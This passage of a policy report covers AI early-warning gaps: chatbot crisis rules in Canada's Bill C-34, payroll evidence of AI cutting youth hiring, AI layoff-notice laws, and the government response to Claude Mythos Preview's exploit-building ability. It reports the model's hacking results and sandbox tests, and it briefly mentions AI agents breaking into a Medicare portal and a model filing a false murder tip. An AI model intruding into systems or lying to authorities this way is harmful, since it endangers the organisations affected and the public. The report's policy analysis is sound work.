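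Canada's Bill C-34 would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure anyone, themselves included, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The bill contains no express duty to inform the police, although later regulations could add measures for such emergencies. Companies would have to tell the new commission what criteria they use for alerting the police, "if any", and how often they alert them. *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece in the Epoch Times, argues that unclear obligations and penalties of up to 3 per cent of global revenue will still push companies to over-comply. Department of Justice Canada's legal review, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights that the bill may affect.

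Under the bill's reporting clause, the commission would learn how many times a company called the police, but not how many times its staff considered calling and decided against it. Tumbler Ridge makes this gap obvious, because the account banned in June 2025 was in the second group. Requiring companies to report the second number as well, with a sample of the reasons for the commission to review in confidence, would intrude on far fewer people than a general duty to alert the police. It would also show whether a stricter duty would produce dozens of extra police reports a year or tens of thousands, which nobody outside the companies can estimate.

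## Early signs of job losses

AI developers are poorly placed to warn a government about job losses because they can see what people do with their models but not how many people their customers employ. Employers have that information, and payroll companies have it for thousands of employers. None of the AI laws described so far requires developers, employers or payroll companies to tell a government that AI has changed hiring, and the developers' safety frameworks don't cover employment.

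One of the first signs came in 2024, when ADP Research, the research arm of the largest US provider of payroll software, found that the country had employed fewer software developers that January than six years earlier. A decline in one occupation could have many causes. In August 2025, three Stanford economists published a broader finding, based on ADP's records for millions of workers. Their data ran to July, so the figures were only weeks old when the study came out, but ChatGPT had been released almost three years earlier.

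### The Stanford payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could in principle do or speed up, and tracks monthly employment in each occupation by age. The latest version, from 12 August 2026 with data up to June 2026, finds no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in highly exposed occupations is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

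The 19 per cent is the gap in employment between more and less exposed occupations, not the share of these jobs that have gone. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations (the top two of five groups) and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. For every 100 young workers at the start, there were 89 in the more exposed occupations at the end and 110 in the rest, and 89 is 19 per cent less than 110. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

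On the newer measure in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the gap grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026, a rapid change for eleven months. The first version of the paper reported a relative decline of 13 per cent, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues put it at 16 per cent in November 2025. Both of those figures were adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so they can't be compared directly with the 19 per cent.

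Most of the adjustment came from employers hiring fewer young people rather than from people losing or leaving jobs. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it to help them with tasks. Young workers also lost ground in jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in jobs that depend on practice. One would expect this pattern if language models were replacing beginners.

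Brynjolfsson and colleagues list weaknesses in their study. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. A major strength of earlier versions was a control for changes in each firm's overall hiring, so that a company cutting all its staff would not look like one replacing its juniors. After they improved their data processing, the estimates with this control still point in the same direction but depend more on the exact statistical model. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

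### Studies that found no clear effect

Researchers at the Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale, measured how the share of workers in each occupation changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. In an article for Brookings, they reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations most at risk. They found that the labour market was broadly stable. The Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

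The Yale and Stanford results are more compatible than the headlines about them suggest. Both teams find no general loss of jobs, and a measure of the occupational mix cannot detect a change in workers' ages within an occupation. For example, if an accounting firm hires two fewer graduates but keeps two older accountants it would otherwise have lost, the number of accountants stays the same.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) is harder to reconcile with Stanford's findings, because it looked at young people directly. It used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to examine graduate unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without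 degrees. Fairlie and Wu also calculated a broader rate that included graduates who said they wanted a job but did not count as unemployed. This rate was nearly two percentage points higher than the standard graduate unemployment rate, but it did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper that the US Census Bureau published in the same month, compares graduates by the AI exposure of their college major. It found that initial employment for the most exposed new graduates fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

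One possible explanation is that a decline among a minority of graduates barely changes the average. If the most exposed majors made up a fifth of graduates, a 5-point drop in their employment would lower employment among all graduates by only 1 point, which a household survey could easily miss. Another is that a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but took a job in a shop is not counted in the unemployment rate. Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against a general crisis for graduates in summer 2026, but weaker evidence against a decline in the particular jobs that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied.

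### Interest rates, over-hiring and offshoring

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and then interest rates rose. Both could explain why young programmers struggled after 2022. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allowed for how strongly rising rates affected different jobs. It kept widening long after rates had peaked. By November 2022, employment of young workers in exposed jobs, compared with that of their peers, was about where it had been before the pandemic, so the later decline was more than a correction for over-hiring.

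These checks make it unlikely that interest rates and over-hiring are the full explanation. Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don’t Blame AI* (2025), an article on the Yale study, mentions other possible causes: tariffs, immigration policy and the number of graduates. The number of graduates is a particular concern because the Stanford gap shrinks when the calculation accounts for education.

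Offshoring is harder to separate from AI. A job that someone can do from home is often one that someone in another country can do for less. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found remained after they controlled for remote work. But Fairlie and Wu, who tested both AI exposure and remote work, found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was linked to remote work, which could be a sign of offshoring.

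Call centres show why it matters whether jobs are counted in one country or worldwide. The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell 3.7 per cent, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to official figures in Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that call-centre employment in the Philippines nearly doubled over a longer period, reaching 2 million in 2025. From these two figures alone, an official might conclude that the American jobs had simply moved to the Philippines.

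A worldwide count of jobs would help test that conclusion, because it does not change when a job moves from one country to another. If the total fell, offshoring alone could not explain the drop, although weaker demand or older kinds of automation could.

AI may also contribute to offshoring. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that labour is easier to trade between countries when language is easier to trade. Fortune cites earlier research in which automatic translation of eBay listings increased international exports by 17.5 per cent. If an agent in Ohio loses a job because AI helps an agent in Manila serve the same customers, a study that subtracts offshoring from AI's effect would not count that loss.

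### Why official statistics warn late

Most governments follow the unemployment rate, which is slow to register a fall in hiring. A company that stops recruiting does not immediately add to unemployment, and the people it would have hired may stay at university, take other work or stop looking. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment. Yet a bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks, twice the present length, only after a sharp rise in the unemployment rate, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). The bill would help after mass layoffs, but a long freeze on junior hiring might never trigger it.

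Household surveys also become imprecise for a single age group in a single occupation. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that 300,000 of the 2.75 million customer service representatives in the United States are aged 22 to 25, and that a survey reaches one person in every 3,000. The survey would include about 100 representatives in that age group.

1. The survey would include about 100 of these young workers.
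2. By chance alone, a count of 100 varies by about 10 (the square root of 100) from one sample to another.
3. Measuring a change takes two counts, one before and one after, and both vary. Their combined error is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.
4. Statisticians usually want a change to be about twice as large as its error before they rule out chance. The change would therefore have to be about 28 people out of 100.

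A quarter of these workers, 75,000 people, could lose their jobs without the survey showing a statistically significant fall. The survey would detect even a true fall of 28 per cent only about half the time. A real survey would probably do slightly worse, because interviewers visit clusters of neighbouring households, and neighbours tend to resemble each other.

Household surveys often interview the same people more than once, which limits the benefit of combining twelve monthly surveys. If each person answered four times in a year, the 1,200 answers would come from only 300 people. The smallest detectable change would then be about 16 per cent, and detecting it would require a full year of data from before the change and another from after it, by which time the graduates would have spent a year looking for work.

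Payroll records largely solve this problem. A company that processed the pay of one in ten of these workers would have 30,000 records, enough, by the same calculation, to detect a change of about 1.6 per cent. That figure covers only random error, and ADP's clients are not a random sample of employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found larger gaps in their ADP sample than in national surveys. The discrepancy is mostly in education, health care and public administration. Payroll data can therefore reveal a small change quickly but give a misleading idea of its size in the whole economy.

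Other private data have the same weakness. The Economic Policy Institute (2026), a think tank, compared official estimates of US job growth with those of Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. For the three months to December 2025, Revelio estimated that the economy gained about 31,000 jobs a month, while the official series showed a loss of about 22,000 a month, so a government official with both series could not have told whether employment was rising or falling.

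The US government also revises its job figures after publishing them. When it reported 165,000 new jobs for October 2026, it raised its figures for August and September by a combined 84,000, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). An official who had issued a warning based on a weak August figure might have had to withdraw it in November.

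The government's best data are its administrative records, which cover far more people than a survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that Census Bureau data show broadly similar patterns by age and industry. But the bureau published its paper on graduates more than a year after the first Stanford study. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that two senators, one from each party, were still pressing for more and better data on AI and work in July 2026.

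### What employers have to report

Several US states have tried to get the information from employers. Most have started with the notices that large employers must already file before a mass layoff, known as WARN notices after the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act.

In March 2025, New York added a question to its layoff notice form asking whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology. After a little more than a year, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had attributed layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) also found no notice that cited AI in the year after the change.

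Elsewhere, employers are much more willing to mention AI. Giella cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, in which employers attributed 142,393 US job cuts to AI between January and November 2026. This was 21 per cent of all cuts the firm counted and 2.6 times the number a year earlier. The contrast with New York's zero is striking, even though the firm's count is national and covers different layoffs.

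Neither number reliably measures AI's effect. A company announcing cuts may credit AI because investors would rather hear about efficiency than falling sales. On a government form, the same company gains nothing by ticking the box and may invite questions from regulators or unions. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". New York's zero is therefore weak evidence that AI caused no layoffs there.

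California requires more detail. Under the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), an employer whose mass layoff is due wholly or in substantial part to AI or other automation must state how many workers it is replacing, their occupations, which of their tasks it will automate and what type of system it will use. The state will publish a summary every quarter. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the law keeps the existing size thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties. A Connecticut act that took effect in October also links layoff notices to AI.

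Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in November 2025. The bill would require listed companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. They would also report posts occupied in the previous quarter that they had decided not to refill because of AI. House members introduced a version in June 2026, but neither bill had become law by early December.

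| Rule | Status | Who reports | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's question on layoff notices | In use since March 2025 | Employers with 50 or more full-time staff that lay off at least 25 people | Smaller layoffs, unfilled posts, hires never made |
| California's SB 951 | Signed 30 September 2026 | Sites with 75 or more staff that lay off at least 50 people within 30 days | The same |
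| Hawley and Warner's bill | Before Congress | Listed companies, federal agencies, and private companies that the Labor Department chooses to include | New posts that a company would otherwise have created |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Legislature passed it in June 2026; awaiting the governor's signature in late August | Employers with more than 50 staff | Smaller employers, changes between yearly reports |

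The New York layoff thresholds come from SHRM, an association of human resources managers.

Layoff notices would miss most of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because the young workers in their study mainly failed to get hired. Call centres, for example, can shrink quickly without laying anyone off. Contact Center Pipeline puts annual staff turnover in US centres at 30 to 45 per cent. At 30 per cent, a centre that stops replacing people who leave will lose about a tenth of its staff in four months without having to file a layoff notice.

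The Hawley and Warner bill would catch this case, since someone held each of those posts in the previous quarter. It would not catch a bank that used to add fifty new analyst posts every autumn and adds none this year, because posts that never existed can't be counted as unfilled. The bill does let the Labor Department ask for other information, which could include a fall in planned recruitment. Reporting would also be fairly slow. For a layoff on 1 January, the employer's report would be due on 30 April and the government's summary on 30 May.

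An earlier version of California's SB 951 would have covered jobs that employers never advertise. It would have required employers to notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, according to an analysis by California State Assembly committee staff. The final law only requires the state's employment department to write a report on AI and hiring by 1 January 2028. The report must cover at least one of four subjects, which include a possible duty to give public notice of such hiring stops, and it may simply summarize existing research.

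New York's AI Labor Information Act would require companies to report to the state each year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to Post Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In late August its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Yearly reports may come too late. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, warn that annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s.

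All these rules also ask employers to say what caused a decision, which many of them won't know. A manager who doesn't replace a junior designer may have been thinking about AI, a tight budget and a lost client. It would be simpler to require companies to report how many people under 26 they hired each quarter, by occupation, and leave the causes to statisticians. Payroll companies already hold much of this information and could report it for their clients, which would spare small employers the paperwork.

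The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, built with ADP Research, already tracks employment by age and AI exposure, and the lab plans to update the study's main results every month. A labour ministry could set a limit on the employment gap between these groups, as researchers have proposed for chatbot harm, and open an inquiry if the gap widens by, say, two points in six months. But the dashboard depends on ADP, a private company, continuing to share its data, and no government has to act on the results.

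### Usage data from AI companies

People have to use AI for a task before it can replace anyone, so usage data should in principle give an earlier warning than employment data. Anthropic's Economic Index uses logs of conversations with its model Claude to estimate how much people use the model for the work of different occupations. Most older measures of exposure to AI rely on expert judgements of what AI could do. An official watching such an index might see accounting tasks move to AI months before accounting firms change their hiring.

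In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), Edlich and Slok of the investment company Apollo Global Management used the index to look for effects on pay and jobs. They compared 321 occupations with high and low scores from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, real wage growth in the high-scoring occupations fell by 6.7 per cent relative to the others, with no detectable change in employment. The decline was 10.7 per cent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and was not significant for top earners.

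This is almost the reverse of the Stanford finding, where employment changed and base pay did not. Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Edlich and Slok compared whole occupations, so stable numbers of older workers could hide a loss of young ones, and their data end in 2025. The two teams also measure exposure differently. Until someone reconciles the results, a ministry would not know whether to prepare for lower wages or fewer jobs.

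Usage data have their own limits. An index built on Claude covers only Claude's users, so if programmers move to a rival product, the index will show less AI use in programming even though the work has not changed. Heavy use can mean either that workers are producing more or that they are about to be replaced. Employers who expect AI to improve may also cut recruitment in an occupation before usage there rises.

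A further difficulty is that AI companies have conflicting interests. A company wants customers to believe that its model can do an employee's work, but it may not want legislators to believe that the model will put many people out of work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a May 2025 forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate roughly half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. This was both an early public warning and a strong claim about what the company's product would be able to do.

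Anthropic's figures may be accurate, but the company chooses what to count and when to publish, and it can stop publishing. A government that wanted to rely on such data would need the same counts from several large developers, in categories the government defined, and the right to check how the companies produced them. It could then compare the counts with payroll records. If automated use rose sharply in one occupation and hiring of young people there fell over the following months, while their hiring held steady in similar occupations with little AI use, the government would have a much better reason to act than either source alone could give it.

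## Claude Mythos Preview and the sudden rise in hacking ability

A developer can test how well its model hacks before any outsider uses it, though it cannot see how the model changes hiring at other companies. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that found and exploited software flaws far better than its predecessors, and said it would not release the model to the public. On the same day the US Treasury Secretary warned the heads of the largest American banks about it. Officials had notice while Anthropic still controlled who could use the model, whereas OpenAI's agents were already inside the Medicare portal when Australian officials heard of them.

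### What Anthropic found and whom it told

An *exploit* is a method or program that uses a flaw in software to attack it. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's developers don't know about, so no fix exists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that came with the announcement, states that Mythos Preview could find zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers with little human guidance, and in many cases turn them into working exploits.

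The clearest comparison with earlier models involves the browser Firefox. Anthropic gave its models a set of known crashes in one version and asked them to build an attack on the part that runs JavaScript, with some of the browser's other defences removed. In earlier work Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably and could use four different flaws. It also solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from an older hacking test, so that test can no longer measure further progress.

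*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Claude Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits worried Anthropic more than its ability to find flaws. The model could combine several small exploits into a complete attack. When outside partners tested an early version, it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, though the simulation had no active defenders. The model failed at a similar exercise on industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

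Anthropic's staff had been using the model widely since 24 February, 42 days before the announcement. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), many partner companies had also used it for several weeks, and the company had been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about its abilities. Government organisations were among the outside testers. Anthropic gives no date for its first contact with officials, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it waited. The public got its first warning by accident, when a draft blog post about the model's risks leaked through a misconfigured website system before the launch, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

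Anthropic limited the model to defensive work by selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, the Linux Foundation and JPMorgan Chase, could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems, as could more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It monitored the partners' use but did not block dangerous requests, because defenders often have to make the same requests as attackers.

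### A capability without a threshold

The safety framework in force on 7 April was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which had taken effect five days earlier. None of its four capability thresholds concerned hacking, although the October 2024 version had already described cyber operations as an area that would "require significant investigation", according to the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*.

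In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic writes that its decision to restrict the model's release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". In the card's formal risk assessment, it concludes that catastrophic risks remain low. A later chapter describes a "step-change" in the model's ability to find and exploit flaws, but a bank supervisor who read only the risk assessment would have found no reason to contact a bank.

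To comply with California's SB 53, Anthropic had also published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it describes as a tiered system for evaluating several risks, including "cyber offense". So it did have a formal way to grade hacking ability. But a new ability is not a critical safety incident under SB 53, whatever tier it reaches, and the public cannot see whether the company's confidential risk summaries mentioned the model.

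One rule in the main policy might have led to an earlier public notice. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that version 3.0, in force when staff began using the model, required Anthropic to publish a discussion of some models used internally within 30 days. If that rule applied from 24 February, the discussion was due on 26 March, twelve days before the system card appeared. But the discussion would only have had to cover the policy's own categories of risk, so it might not have mentioned hacking.

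Developers have a reason for being slow to define a threshold for hacking ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the task "inherently difficult" in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), because people keep discovering new flaws and patching old ones. An ability that is alarming today may be ordinary in a year. This is a good argument against a permanent definition of "too dangerous", but a warning to government could depend on the size of a change instead. A developer could report a jump from two exploits in several hundred attempts to reliable success without first deciding whether it amounts to a catastrophic risk.

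### The effect on banks, hospitals and maintainers

Even a good capability threshold describes only what a model can do in a test. The danger to a bank also depends on how old its software is, how many undiscovered flaws it contains and how fast staff can install a fix without interrupting payments. A hospital may run equipment it cannot easily take out of service for an update. A volunteer who maintains free software may suddenly receive more valid bug reports than one person can read.

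Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by the start of June the project's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, an average of about 200 each. Someone has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and distribute it, and then every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Until they do, anyone else who finds the flaw can exploit it, including an attacker with a similar model.

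No AI safety framework covered these effects, and a developer could not measure most of them. Anthropic could count the flaws its model found, but it could not know how many community banks would still be running the old software six months later. Bank supervisors, health authorities and software maintainers hold that information, so an early warning about hacking ability is only useful if it gets from the developer to these bodies quickly. In April the Treasury passed the warning on to the largest banks.

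### The warning's path through government

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since wide internal use began | Who was legally bound to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Treasury meeting with bank chiefs | 42 | Nobody |
| 13 May | Letter from members of the House | 78 | Nobody |
| 2 June | Executive order | 98 | Federal agencies |
| 22 June | Five Eyes statement | 118 | Nobody |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called bank chiefs to the Treasury at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) lists the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those invited. Many of the chiefs were already in Washington for another meeting. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about Mythos Preview and similar future models and were taking precautions.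 *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Bessent was particularly concerned about payment systems, because banks feared an outage that would stop them from sending money.

The meeting produced no order or rule, but it presented the risk to people who could move staff and money within days. The Bank of Canada followed by meeting the country's major banks about the model on 10 April, and the Bank of England was planning a similar meeting.

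Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until "our officials have figured everything out", but in its documents Anthropic presents the restricted release as its own decision, based on its test results. Both accounts could be partly true, but the government had no evident legal power to stop a release, so any agreement would have been voluntary.

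Members of the House Homeland Security Committee received a briefing on the model in May, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). On 13 May, a bipartisan group led by Bob Latta and Doris Matsui, with 35 signatories according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Plead for AI Vulnerability Disclosure Plan*, wrote to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. They warned that existing processes could not handle flaws discovered on this scale (Office of Representative Latta, 2026). They asked for a joint plan with industry to coordinate the large number of reports expected, wider access to the new tools for trusted defenders, and advice on whether and how the government could support American software.

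The letter had no legal force, and its influence is hard to judge. The White House was already considering an order, but disagreements over how aggressive new rules should be had delayed it, according to Axios' *Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats* (2026). President Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He signed a reduced version on 2 June, which shortened the government review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

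### What the June order changed

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) deals separately with models' hacking ability and its effects. To measure the ability, it tells agencies to develop a classified test. The director of the NSA then decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set this up.

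To address the effects, the order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate the search for flaws, check them and decide which to fix first. It also told CISA to make it easier for state and local authorities, and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, to obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations have small security teams and were not at the Treasury in April.

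By mid-July the government had a bank cybersecurity hub called Gold Eagle, which appears to be the clearinghouse the order asked for. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank that submits its security flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits, a liability problem that also affects incident reports.

Some summaries of the order, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, describe the government's early access as starting 30 days before public release. The order counts the 30 days back from release to trusted partners, which can come much earlier than public release. If Anthropic's partners had received Mythos Preview on 17 March, three weeks before the announcement, a full 30-day window would have opened on 15 February, nine days before Anthropic let its own staff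 use the model widely. The company would have had to show the government an unfinished model or make its partners wait. Because the order says "up to" 30 days, a developer can avoid this choice by giving the government as little as one day of access.

The scheme is voluntary, and the order bars any reading of it as a licensing or approval requirement. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that the May draft did the same, so the retreat was more about the length of the review than its legal force. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had proposed a stronger incentive in May. It wanted the government to screen the most advanced models before release and deny contracts to companies whose models failed, according to the Miami Herald.

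Some early access also predated the order. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation was already reviewing some models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. The order added a role for the NSA, a government-set threshold for hacking ability and a link to the agencies that look after banks and infrastructure. Outsiders cannot judge where the threshold lies because the test is classified.

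### "The timeline is not years, it is months"

On 22 June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned the leaders of organisations that they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. They wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Their statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), urges leaders to act but creates no new duty.

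The Five Eyes joint statement was useful mainly because of the audience it could reach. A security chief in Wellington or Ottawa who had failed to get a budget in April could now show the board a warning from the national cyber agency. It was less useful as evidence. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* notes that the agencies did not specifically cite secret sources for their forecast, and Anthropic had already predicted in April that such abilities would soon spread to other developers. The joint statement came 76 days after Anthropic's announcement, which is a long delay if those abilities spread within months.

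### Early access and those left out

Access to a model like Mythos Preview is the most useful form of warning for a company with the right staff, because the company can use the model to find specific flaws in its systems instead of only knowing that they probably exist. This makes the choice of partners contentious. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the named launch partners, all of which were based in the United States. Foreign banks and smaller American ones had to rely on fixes from their software suppliers and on what their regulators could tell them.

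Some regulators also lacked access to the model. The Federal Reserve helped warn banks in April but then went at least three months without access, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), published in late July. Other institutions used that time to start repairing their systems. Fed examiners could ask a bank whether it had fixed its flaws but could not run the same model to check the answer.

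Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, the day Trump signed the order. The argument over access continued, and the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published a letter on access to AI models dated 3 August, two days after the order's deadline for the voluntary scheme. The letter was addressed to the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce, among others. In October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals could apply.

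One reason to keep the group small was that each new user is another route by which the model can get out. By late April there were reports that someone had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through an outside supplier. The accounting firm SingerLewak's briefing, *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* (2026), notes that Anthropic had not named the supplier or described what went wrong. If the reports are right, the restriction failed at least once within about three weeks, and organisations without access bore the risk without getting the benefit.

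### Whether the announcement was marketing

Some people dismissed the announcement as marketing hype, and Anthropic did stand to gain from it. The company described its product as too powerful to sell openly, gave selected customers free credits, and set a high price for use after the credits ran out ($25 per million units of text going in and $125 per million coming out). At first, outsiders could check only part of the evidence, because Anthropic was withholding details of many flaws until the maintainers had fixed them.

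The AI Security Institute, a British government body, soon tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. It called the model a "step up" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, though it added that hacking ability was already improving rapidly. Digital Today reported that the model succeeded at 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level tasks. In May the institute tested a newer version. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that it completed one simulated attack in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. The independent developer Simon Willison had accepted the case for restriction on the first day, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

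The suspicion about motive is harder to dismiss, but a warning can be accurate and also good for sales. A larger problem for governments is that companies have a commercial interest in publicizing only some dangers. A warning that a model is very good at hacking also advertises a skill that security firms will pay for, whereas a warning that a model makes vulnerable users more delusional gives no one a reason to buy it. Officials who rely on companies to volunteer warnings should expect to hear sooner about dangers that help sell the model than about those that don't.

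### An early notice that no rule required

This is the most successful of the cases so far in terms of timing. Defenders had a head start, the banks heard on the day of the announcement, and within eight weeks the president had ordered agencies to prepare.

But Anthropic chose to give this early notice. Its main safety policy did not require it to restrict the model, and no incident law required it to tell anyone. It also had a reason to keep quiet, because it was fighting the Pentagon in court over being labelled a supply-chain risk. An appeals court refused to suspend that label in the week of the announcement. Another company in that position might have told officials as little as possible, and the June order would not have compelled it to say more.

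Other developers were close behind. By June, CyberScoop was citing OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's later model, Fable 5, as examples of advanced hacking ability. It also described AI companies' efforts to withhold such models or restrict access to them. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that Anthropic has already made Fable 5 available to users worldwide, with filters that sort cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign, and block or monitor the more dangerous ones.

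OpenAI's record shows how much early warning depends on the developer. Its safety framework, unlike Anthropic's main policy, has a threshold for hacking. Yet three months after the Mythos announcement made the danger clear to the industry, Hugging Face learned from its own intrusion alarms what an unreleased OpenAI model could do.

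## AI agents with no developer to report on them

The break-ins and false submissions of 2026 all came from models whose developers could, in principle, look up what the models had done. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records, and Anthropic traced the false murder tip to one of its own models. Nobody holds such records for an agent that a hobbyist or a five-person firm built from free parts.

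The builder of such an agent downloads an *open-weight model*, which anyone can copy and run outside its developer's view, and a program such as Ollama to run it. Tools then let the model read files, control a browser or send a payment. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 machines in 130 countries that ran Ollama and were open to the internet. A little over 30 per cent of them were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026). About 48 per cent of all the machines advertised that their models could use tools.

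The true number of such machines could be much higher or lower than 175,000. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so the scans missed every machine whose owner hadn't changed that setting. But the scans ran for 293 days, and 36 per cent of the machines they found appeared only once, so the number reachable at any one time was far below 175,000.

### Why frontier AI laws do not reach them

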